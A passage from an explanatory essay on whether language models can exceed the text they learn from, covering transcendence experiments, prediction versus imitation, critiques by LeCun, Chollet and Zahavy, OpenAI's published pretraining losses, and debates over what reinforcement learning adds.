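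A hundred times more games from the same kinds of players would therefore let a model estimate the vote more precisely, but would not change which move wins the vote in positions that most players misunderstand. The experiment disproves the claim that a model cannot beat its best teacher, but not the weaker claim that a model cannot correct errors its teachers share. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert.

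### Combining what different people know

People also know different things, which gives a model other ways to outdo them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this with invented facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest, had them write short paragraphs, and trained GPT-2 on the results.

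When the experts' errors were random, a model trained on 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly, even though each expert knew only 20% of the facts. An answer given by only a fifth of the experts could still be the most common one because the wrong answers were so scattered. Abreu and colleagues point out that real errors are rarely this independent, since people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions.

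A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Take two writers, a and b. For a given question, let r_a and r_b be how well each would answer it, and let g_a and g_b be the probabilities that a text on the question comes from each of them. For the model to beat both writers in this way, the average of

(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

over all questions must be positive. In other words, the better-informed writer on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it. A lawyer who writes about law and a cryptographer who writes about codes could together train a model that knows more than either.

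This condition is another reason to value some of the unused text more than the rest. Engineers' work emails are probably mostly about engineering they understand, while many people on social media write confidently about subjects they barely know. A hundred times more of that social media writing could strengthen popular errors as easily as correct them.

Models can also combine facts that no single person knows all of. If one writer mentions the town where a composer was born and another mentions which country that town is in, a model may be able to name the composer's country of birth even if neither writer could. That answer follows from what the two wrote. A model can therefore know far more than any individual without exceeding what people could work out from everything they collectively know.

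### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, objects to the imitation argument more fundamentally in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He argues that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the person it predicts. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. A person can write "2021, 43, 47" just by multiplying 43 by 47. A model that reads from left to right gets 2021 first and has to factor it to predict the rest, which is harder.

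Much ordinary text is likewise harder to predict than to write. A scientist can copy a result from an instrument, but a model must work out how the experiment went to predict the sentence reporting it. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict one word at a time. Yudkowsky also points out that training teaches a model to predict human errors, which is different from being prone to them. For example, someone who can predict exactly which mistake a chess player will make next may well be the stronger player.

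Sutskever gave a similar example in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). On the last page of a detective novel, the detective gathers everyone and is about to say the criminal's name. The novelist already knows the name, but a model must follow the plot and weigh the clues to predict it. Sutskever concludes that better prediction of the next word means better understanding of the text.

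The example also shows why training may do little to encourage such reasoning. Suppose there are six equally likely suspects, and a model learns to give the real culprit a probability of 80%. Its loss on the name falls from 1.79 nats to 0.22. But a novel of 100,000 words has about 133,000 tokens, so if the name is a single token, the average loss over the book falls by only about 0.00001 nats. A model could lower its loss far more by getting slightly better at predicting common phrases.

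In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever explained how a language model might surpass people. A user could ask it what a person with exceptional insight and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, a model that understood how ordinary people's thoughts lead to their actions might be able to extrapolate to what that person would do. Sutskever expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". The chess experiment doesn't test his idea, because those models improved by removing errors, which doesn't require extrapolating to a better player.

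### What training can reach

A perfect predictor of human text would need abilities far beyond any person's, but no real model will predict text perfectly. Some readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that there is no reason to expect existing designs to come close with realistic amounts of text. One pointed to web pages that explain encryption keys, where perfect prediction could require factoring numbers hundreds of digits long. Nobody knows a practical way to do this, and a hundred times more examples would hardly help a model find one.

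Yudkowsky replied that he was disputing a narrower claim, that a model trained to imitate human text cannot become smarter than the people who wrote it. He seems to be right that it is false, because the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. But we can infer very little from this about how far a particular model will get, which depends on its design, size and training text.

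The floor in Hoffmann's scaling law, E, does not show this difference. E was described earlier as the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, but experiments can only estimate the loss that a certain kind of model would approach. *On AI Scaling* gives an example. If text contains 2 bits of real randomness per token, but the model's best possible parameter settings leave a loss of 2.1 bits, then the floor is 2.1. The floor includes anything that this kind of model can never learn to predict, and extra text cannot remove that part of the loss.

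Language models passed people at predicting text years ago, so human ability is not a ceiling on prediction. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that, on ordinary web text, people did worse than even models with about a billion parameters, both at guessing the next token and at estimating its probability. But models of that size could barely do arithmetic, so their advantage in prediction did not make them better than people at reasoning.

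*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may beat people at predicting the next token partly because they store more general knowledge, and that they could still be poor at planning. If so, a hundredfold increase in text could make a model even better at prediction but leave its weaknesses largely unchanged.

### Is text the wrong material?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who for years led AI research at Meta, thinks people learn most of what they know about the physical world by seeing and acting, much of it before they can speak. Text leaves out most of this knowledge because readers already have it. Hardly anyone writes that a cup moves with the table it stands on. If he is right, a hundred times more text would teach a model many facts but do little to improve its understanding of physical situations, and video or experience with robots would help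 much more.

Sutskever replies that information about the senses does get into text, but slowly. He told Huang that models trained only on text can learn that red is more like orange than like blue. A person hears about a billion words in a lifetime and so depends heavily on vision, whereas a model can partly make up for its lack of vision with trillions of words. He compares this to an exchange rate between text and images.

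At that rate, text may be a very inefficient substitute. Qwen3's training set is equivalent to about 27 trillion words, or 27,000 human lifetimes of listening. If a model still lacks some simple physical knowledge after that much text, training on a hundred times more does not look like a good way to supply it. The colour example is evidence against the strongest version of LeCun's view, that text can teach nothing about what things look like, but few people would defend that version.

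Better training data might not be enough either. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes work by Keyon Vafa and Peter Chang on whether models trained to predict data in a field also learn how that field works. Vafa says they found that even in basic mechanics, the models have "a long way to go". A model can predict well by using shortcuts, and it could do that with measurements or video as easily as with text.

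LeCun also criticises generating text one token at a time. As one of Yudkowsky's readers explains the argument, a model learns to continue text that people wrote, but when it generates a long answer it must continue its own. Each mistake takes it further from anything it has seen, and it continues as if the mistake were true. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a serious error, and the model never recovered from one, it would have a 37% chance of generating 1,000 tokens without a serious error and almost no chance of generating 10,000. If more text halved the error rate, answers could be about twice as long at the same risk, but their length would still be limited.

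This argument now looks weak. Another reader replied that people also make mistakes while thinking or writing, but notice and correct them. In 2023, ChatGPT was poor at this, and someone who played chess with it found that it almost never recognised its own illegal moves. OpenAI reports that models have since produced long solutions to open mathematical problems. This would be nearly impossible if every error were permanent. However, those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show that more text alone would have solved the problem.

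### Having skills and acquiring them

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks from little experience. A model that does a thousand tasks well after seeing millions of examples of each may be very skilled but not very intelligent. In the original ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

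Chollet's distinction implies that a hundred times more text would mostly give models more skills. They might seem more intelligent only because fewer of the tasks people give them would be unfamiliar. If more text also made models learn new tasks from fewer examples, that would count against this prediction.

GPT-3 offers some evidence of that kind, since predicting text gave it some ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Larger models were better at this than smaller ones trained on the same amount of text, so this is evidence about the effect of model size. Models now score far higher on ARC than they did when Chollet made his argument, but their post-training has also changed a lot, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to pretraining text.

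According to The Decoder, Cambridge researcher Adam Hunt thinks the early models were versatile because they were trained on a very broad collection of text, not because they had general understanding, and that newer models are becoming more specialised. He is about 40% confident in his view. If he is right about the early models, more varied text could still make a model useful for more kinds of work, even if its ability to learn stayed the same.

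### Inventing an explanation

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models cannot invent the basic assumptions of a new scientific theory. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule that fits many examples, and abduction proposes a cause for something surprising. Zahavy thinks models are good at induction and rapidly getting better at deduction, but lack a mechanism for the kind of abduction that proposes a cause nobody has described before.

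Zahavy's main example is Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement. Experiments had shown that a body's weight and its resistance to acceleration are proportional to within one part in a billion. The one known discrepancy was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce, and Zahavy thinks it would have been more likely to add the missing planet than to revise the theory of space and time.

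Einstein instead imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space, who would see objects drop as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Zahavy accepts that a current model, given this principle and Einstein's other assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. It might also avoid the mistake that made Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann abandon nearly correct equations in 1913. But it could not come up with the principle, Zahavy argues, because Einstein got that from imagined physical experience. He proposes giving models simulated worlds in which they can act and try out such thought experiments.

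On his account, more text would not help with this, because it would only give models more examples to generalise from and more premises to reason with. The theory of separate skills suggests a similar conclusion, because a revolutionary theory would barely help a model predict text written by people who believed the old one.

But even without surprising measurements, Einstein had a problem to work from. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein was motivated by a conflict between Newton's forces acting at a distance and the newer theories of electromagnetic fields. That conflict was in the physics literature, and Zahavy thinks a model could find such contradictions by reading. The disagreement is then about whether a model could think of the right way to resolve one.

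In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) reply that physical imagination cannot be essential. In 1900 Max Planck solved a puzzle about the radiation of hot objects by proposing that energy comes in fixed amounts, and he did not need to imagine any bodily experience to do it. Planck's case is a good counterexample to the claim about experience but a weaker one to the claim about prediction error, since he was trying to explain measurements. Balani and Panda are no more optimistic about text, because they think a system revises its basic beliefs only if being wrong has physical consequences for it, and that a model whose parameters no longer change faces none, whatever its size.

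*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that models have absorbed patterns of human abduction from writing and can therefore produce creative explanations without verifying them. If so, records of how researchers arrived at their ideas might improve a model's guesses, though someone would still have to test the guesses.

There is little direct evidence so far. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) breaks the jump into four steps and tests the first two. It gives models problems whose stated conditions rule out the usual answer. Several models dropped that answer and found a correct one. But the researchers supplied the conditions, whereas the harder part of Einstein's achievement was deciding which conditions a new theory should meet.

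*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, because an AI system called Co-Scientist has generated hypotheses and laboratory experiments have confirmed some of their predictions. This counts against the claim that models cannot propose useful new explanations. Zahavy could answer that a hypothesis in biology usually combines existing concepts, while Einstein's principle changed the concepts themselves. He could give a similar answer about models that prove open conjectures, because someone else chose the axioms and the question.

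If only a change as large as Einstein's counts as a jump, almost no human scientist has made one, so a model's failure to make one is weak evidence about its usefulness in research. A fairer test would be to train a model only on text from before 1907 and see whether it could arrive at Einstein's principle. But far less text survives from that period than developers now use, so the model might fail simply because it had too little training data.

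## What have larger pretraining runs added, and what has other training added?

Larger pretraining runs have mostly given models broader knowledge and better predictions. Most of the gains in reasoning between 2023 and late 2025 seem to have come from reinforcement learning and letting models reason longer before they answer. In 2026 pretraining also began to improve quickly, which makes the two contributions harder to separate.

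### The doubts of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Some employees said it was not reliably better at programming. The article attributed the smaller improvement partly to a shortage of good new text. A month later, in the talk mentioned earlier, Sutskever said the field had reached "peak data". He argued that computers would keep getting faster, but that there is only one internet.

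OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that each half step in the GPT numbering had meant about ten times as much pretraining computation. He found GPT-4.5 a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to pin down. OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, an updated version of GPT-4, and with o3-mini, a small model that reinforcement learning had taught to reason before answering:

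| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 was far better at recalling facts than either of the other models, but o3-mini was much better at mathematics. GPT-4.5's advantage fits the evidence that models learn rare facts better with more parameters and more examples. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's size or how much text it was trained on, so either a larger model or more text could explain its better factual recall.

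Toby Ord thought the jump to GPT-4.5 was smaller than earlier ones. He recalled that people needed entirely new tests to measure what GPT-4 could do when it replaced GPT-3.5, whereas GPT-4.5 seemed to improve by about half the range of a single test. Prediction error could still have fallen exactly as expected from the scaling laws, which Ord did not claim had failed, while each further fall brought less practical benefit, as in his nursery rhyme example.

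Ord accepted that this evidence was subjective. The timing of the release also made GPT-4.5 look less impressive. Users were comparing it with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had improved several times since 2023. They could also compare it with reasoning models, which had appeared a few months earlier and did better on the kinds of problem that people like to use as tests.

### OpenAI's measurements

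Outsiders had little direct evidence on whether pretraining was still improving until OpenAI's Pachocki published the log-perplexities, or losses, of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) dates his post to 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they can monitor AI systems better, and he offered OpenAI's figures as a start.

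The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's code that OpenAI kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives the losses that Pachocki states in the post, with the corresponding perplexities:

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
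| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

The decline was not steady. As thezvi reads the graph, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, began to fall with GPT-5.3, and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2, with another gap between that model and one that OpenAI has not released. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as confirmation that pretraining never stopped working and only attracted less attention than reinforcement learning. That is true of the whole period, but anyone who had seen only the points up to GPT-5.2 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had stalled.

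The later fall is probably too large to be explained by more text alone. Between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76, the probability given to the correct token rose by about 16% on average. By Hoffmann's formula, a hundred times more text would raise it by only 2% to 5%. The comparison is rough, because the formula's constants come from general text and OpenAI measured the loss on code. Even so, something besides the amount of text probably changed, such as model size, training methods or the mixture of text.

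Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 to research, investment in computation and, to a smaller extent, automation. He says AI systems have already helped design the most recent models. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of release dates, which would show whether OpenAI was getting more out of each FLOP or using more FLOPs. Separating the causes completely would also require the amount and kind of text used for each model, which OpenAI has not published. The series is therefore good evidence that pretraining can still improve, but very weak evidence that the improvement comes from more text.

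### What could distort the curve

A model's loss on code depends partly on how much code it was trained on. Pachocki concedes that this loss would be a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. The same problem could affect newer models to a lesser degree. If OpenAI raised the share of code in its training text from 10% to 30%, the loss on its own codebase would probably fall, even if the total amount of text stayed the same and the model got no better at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the unexciting choices that may lead to future gains.

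A change of tokenizer could have distorted the early part of the curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o another, and thezvi notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The loss is an average per token, and a longer token is usually harder to predict. To compare models fairly, one can divide by the length of the tokens:

bits per byte = loss / (0.693 × bytes per token)

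Dividing a loss in nats by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts it to bits. If GPT-4 has a loss of 0.91 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes of code, its loss is 0.33 bits per byte. An equally good model whose tokens were 10% longer would have a loss of about 1.00 nats per token, so a real improvement could look like no change. A new tokenizer could hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it could not explain the fall that began with GPT-5.3 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

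Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, especially as OpenAI admits that the test set is small. A small test set matters less for comparing models than for measuring any one of them, because every model is tested on the same easy and difficult passages. But a few thousand files from one company can share peculiarities that happen to favour some models. For example, a recent model might have learned about a software library that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4. If AI systems wrote part of the snapshot, models trained on similar machine-written code might also predict that part more accurately.

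PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a more general objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. A model that predicts text well also predicts the errors people make in it. Pachocki acknowledges that the loss does not correspond to any task people care about, but he values it because models have so far gained new abilities as it fell.

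With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same test set and reported a loss of 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described this as close to the loss of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman suggests that developers with other tokenizers use bits per byte. Microsoft's result makes it less likely that the recent losses are peculiar to OpenAI's models, but it does not test the earlier part of the curve.

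### New abilities at the same loss

If the flat stretch is real, pretraining made no progress for almost three years, at least as measured on code, so whatever models gained in that time probably came from something else.

They gained a great deal. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs François Chollet's tests, released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. Ordinary people can solve these, but language models that answered without reasoning first scored 0%. The foundation's scores for OpenAI's models show what happened next:

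| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | 0% |
| o3 (medium reasoning) | April 2025 | 53% | Under 3% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | August 2025 | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 (highest reasoning) | December 2025 | 86% | 53% |

The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* called the result clear evidence that leading models had far less than human-level general intelligence. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 solved more than half of the benchmark's puzzles. Its base model had about the same loss on code as GPT-4's.

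The main change was that models learned to reason at length. OpenAI's models learned through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning, try several approaches and check their work. The same model can also score higher when it reasons for longer. On ARC-AGI-1, o4-mini scored 21% at its low reasoning setting and 41% at medium. At the highest setting, however, o3 and o4-mini often failed to return an answer, and the ARC Prize Foundation left those runs out of its rankings.

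The loss cannot measure this kind of progress. As Pachocki points out, step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity is measured without letting the model work anything out before it predicts each token.

The experiment has flaws. Two base models with equal losses on code may differ in other ways, and GPT-5.2's base model may have learned more about images, other subjects or puzzles. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports improvements in vision and in handling long inputs, either of which might help with ARC's grid puzzles. Developers can also generate similar puzzles for training, so some of the gain may be specific to such tests. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its test puzzles off the web, which prevents models from memorising the answers but not from training on similar puzzles.

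OpenAI's use of computation is consistent with the scores. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the only GPT model to use less training computation than its predecessor. OpenAI focused on expanding post-training for a smaller model. GPT-5 was nonetheless much better at mathematics and programming than GPT-4.5, so for these tasks post-training was a better use of computation at the time than a larger pretraining run.

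DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, provides a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to an existing base model, with no human examples of reasoning. The model was rewarded for correct final answers and for keeping its reasoning separate from the answer. Its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands as training reinforced longer reasoning. The pretraining text was the same for both scores.

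The pretraining text may have contributed to this improvement too. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in its training set included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model had probably seen a lot of worked reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Without those examples, the model might have improved less.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model abilities that its base model lacked or only makes it use existing ones more often. If it only draws out existing abilities, pretraining still determines which abilities a model can have, and a shortage of new text could become a limit again.

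In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued that pretraining does set the limit. They compared base models with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning, and gave each of them many attempts at every problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts.

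A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Reinforcement learning raises A to 60% but makes the model abandon the unusual approach that occasionally solved B, so B falls to zero:

| | Average success, 1 attempt | Average success, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 50% |

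Reinforcement learning has made the model much more useful to someone who wants one good answer, but has reduced the range of problems it can ever solve. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training had mainly changed how likely the model was to use each method it had already learned. When they instead trained a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, it could solve a wider range of problems. In their view, reinforcement learning selects from what a base model has already learned, while new text can add to it.

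One reply is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A team led by Xumeng Wen at Microsoft Research therefore used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. By that standard, the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead on AIME problems even after many attempts.

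Guessing can't be the whole explanation, though. Yue's team read samples of the base models' reasoning on hard problems and found some valid solutions. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

NVIDIA researchers replied differently in May 2025, arguing that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions. On some of the puzzles, the original model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded regularly. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the original had been weakest. In mathematics, where the original was already strong, the range sometimes narrowed, as Yue had found. The original model's developers had already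 trained it on DeepSeek's written reasoning, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning can add to a model that has seen good examples, rather than to a plain base model.

A new ability can also come from combining old ones. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, giving each a meaningless name so that they could not have appeared in its pretraining data. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations. The model could then solve some problems that combined three or more, which it had almost never managed before. Training on correct worked solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The skill of combining the operations seems to have been new.

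### Why the base model still matters

Part of the dispute is about what it means for a base model to have an ability. A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, however small, so with enough attempts it would eventually produce any proof ever written. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in 10³⁰. If reinforcement learning raises accuracy to 99% per step, the chance becomes 37%. For users this is a new ability, because nobody would ever have found the proof by sampling from the base model, although one could say that training only drew out a solution the model could already produce.

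Reinforcement learning still depends on pretraining, because a model learns little from a problem it never solves. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the chance of getting at least one success to reinforce in 1,000 attempts is 0.1%. If better pretraining raises the rate to one in a thousand, the chance is 63%. An improvement in the base model that no user would notice could therefore determine whether later training works.

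Developers can partly avoid the problem by starting with easier tasks and moving to harder ones as the model improves. But the easier tasks have to teach skills that the harder ones need. If a task needs a method that the model has never encountered and can't assemble from methods it knows, the model may get no reward however long it tries.

A controlled experiment from December 2025 supports this account. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue at Carnegie Mellon University trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what was in each model's pretraining data. Reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve when the training problems were slightly harder than those it had already mastered. Training on problems it could already solve only made it succeed more often, and it learned almost nothing from problems far beyond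 its level.

The researchers also varied how often each kind of setting appeared in the pretraining text. Reinforcement learning helped the models transfer their reasoning to a setting that made up as little as 1% of the text, but not to one they had never seen. The models were small and the problems artificial, so the 1% figure may not apply elsewhere. But if the pattern holds, the variety of unused text matters more than its volume. Some records of an unfamiliar kind of work might give reinforcement learning enough to build on, while a hundred times more web pages of the usual kind would add few new starting points.

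OpenAI's history fits this pattern. According to Pachocki, GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning, which led the company to develop that ability further and build its reasoning models. Larger-scale pretraining had produced a useful but unreliable skill, and reinforcement learning then made it much stronger. Raschka similarly thinks pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task. Yuan's experiment suggests that post-training can do more than this, since it can also teach a model to combine skills in ways it could not before.

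### The base models of 2026

Several companies described their 2026 models as different in kind from earlier ones. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and at first offered only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In a test of turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

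Judged by reliability, this is clearly a qualitative change, because the earlier model could do the task but too rarely for anyone to depend on it. Anthropic said it had not specifically trained Mythos Preview for such attacks, and that the skill followed from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. The ability was therefore unplanned, but it may not have come from pretraining, because post-training can also improve all three. Anthropic describes the training text only as a mixture of public web pages, other public and private data, and synthetic text, and gives no amounts.

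GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, was built on a new base model known internally as Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said its pretraining drew on about two years of research. Yet thezvi observes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5 have similar losses at predicting code on OpenAI's graph, even though GPT-5.5 came out more than a year later and was far more capable. Either the new base model was better in ways that this loss does not measure, or most of the difference came from later training. The new base model may also have reached the same loss with fewer parameters, so it would take less compute to run and be easier to train with reinforcement learning.

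GPT-6 followed in September with a clearly lower loss. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and work on alignment together, without separating their effects. It reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation released that test in March, no leading model had reached 1%.

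Some of that score depended on software outside the model. The foundation measured 99.9% when the model ran with features OpenAI had designed for managing long contexts, but 62.7% with the standard program it uses to compare different developers' models. The model was the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference came from neither pretraining nor reinforcement learning. Even the lower score is an enormous improvement in six months, and it counts against the view that models trained mainly on human text can only repeat familiar tasks. But we can learn little from it about what more such text would do.

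Anthropic has not published losses for its base models, so nobody outside the company can check whether Mythos Preview had a similar fall in loss. thezvi urged Anthropic to publish them, but noted that its recent stock market listing may limit what it can disclose before 14 December 2026. Until more developers publish their losses, the evidence linking falling loss to the abilities of 2026 models will come mainly from one company's series.

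Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects the loss to fall more slowly as it approaches its floor, with each small fall corresponding to a larger gain in intelligence. The size of that gain depends on the floor, which nobody knows. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the remaining error, compared with only 15% if it were 0.30.
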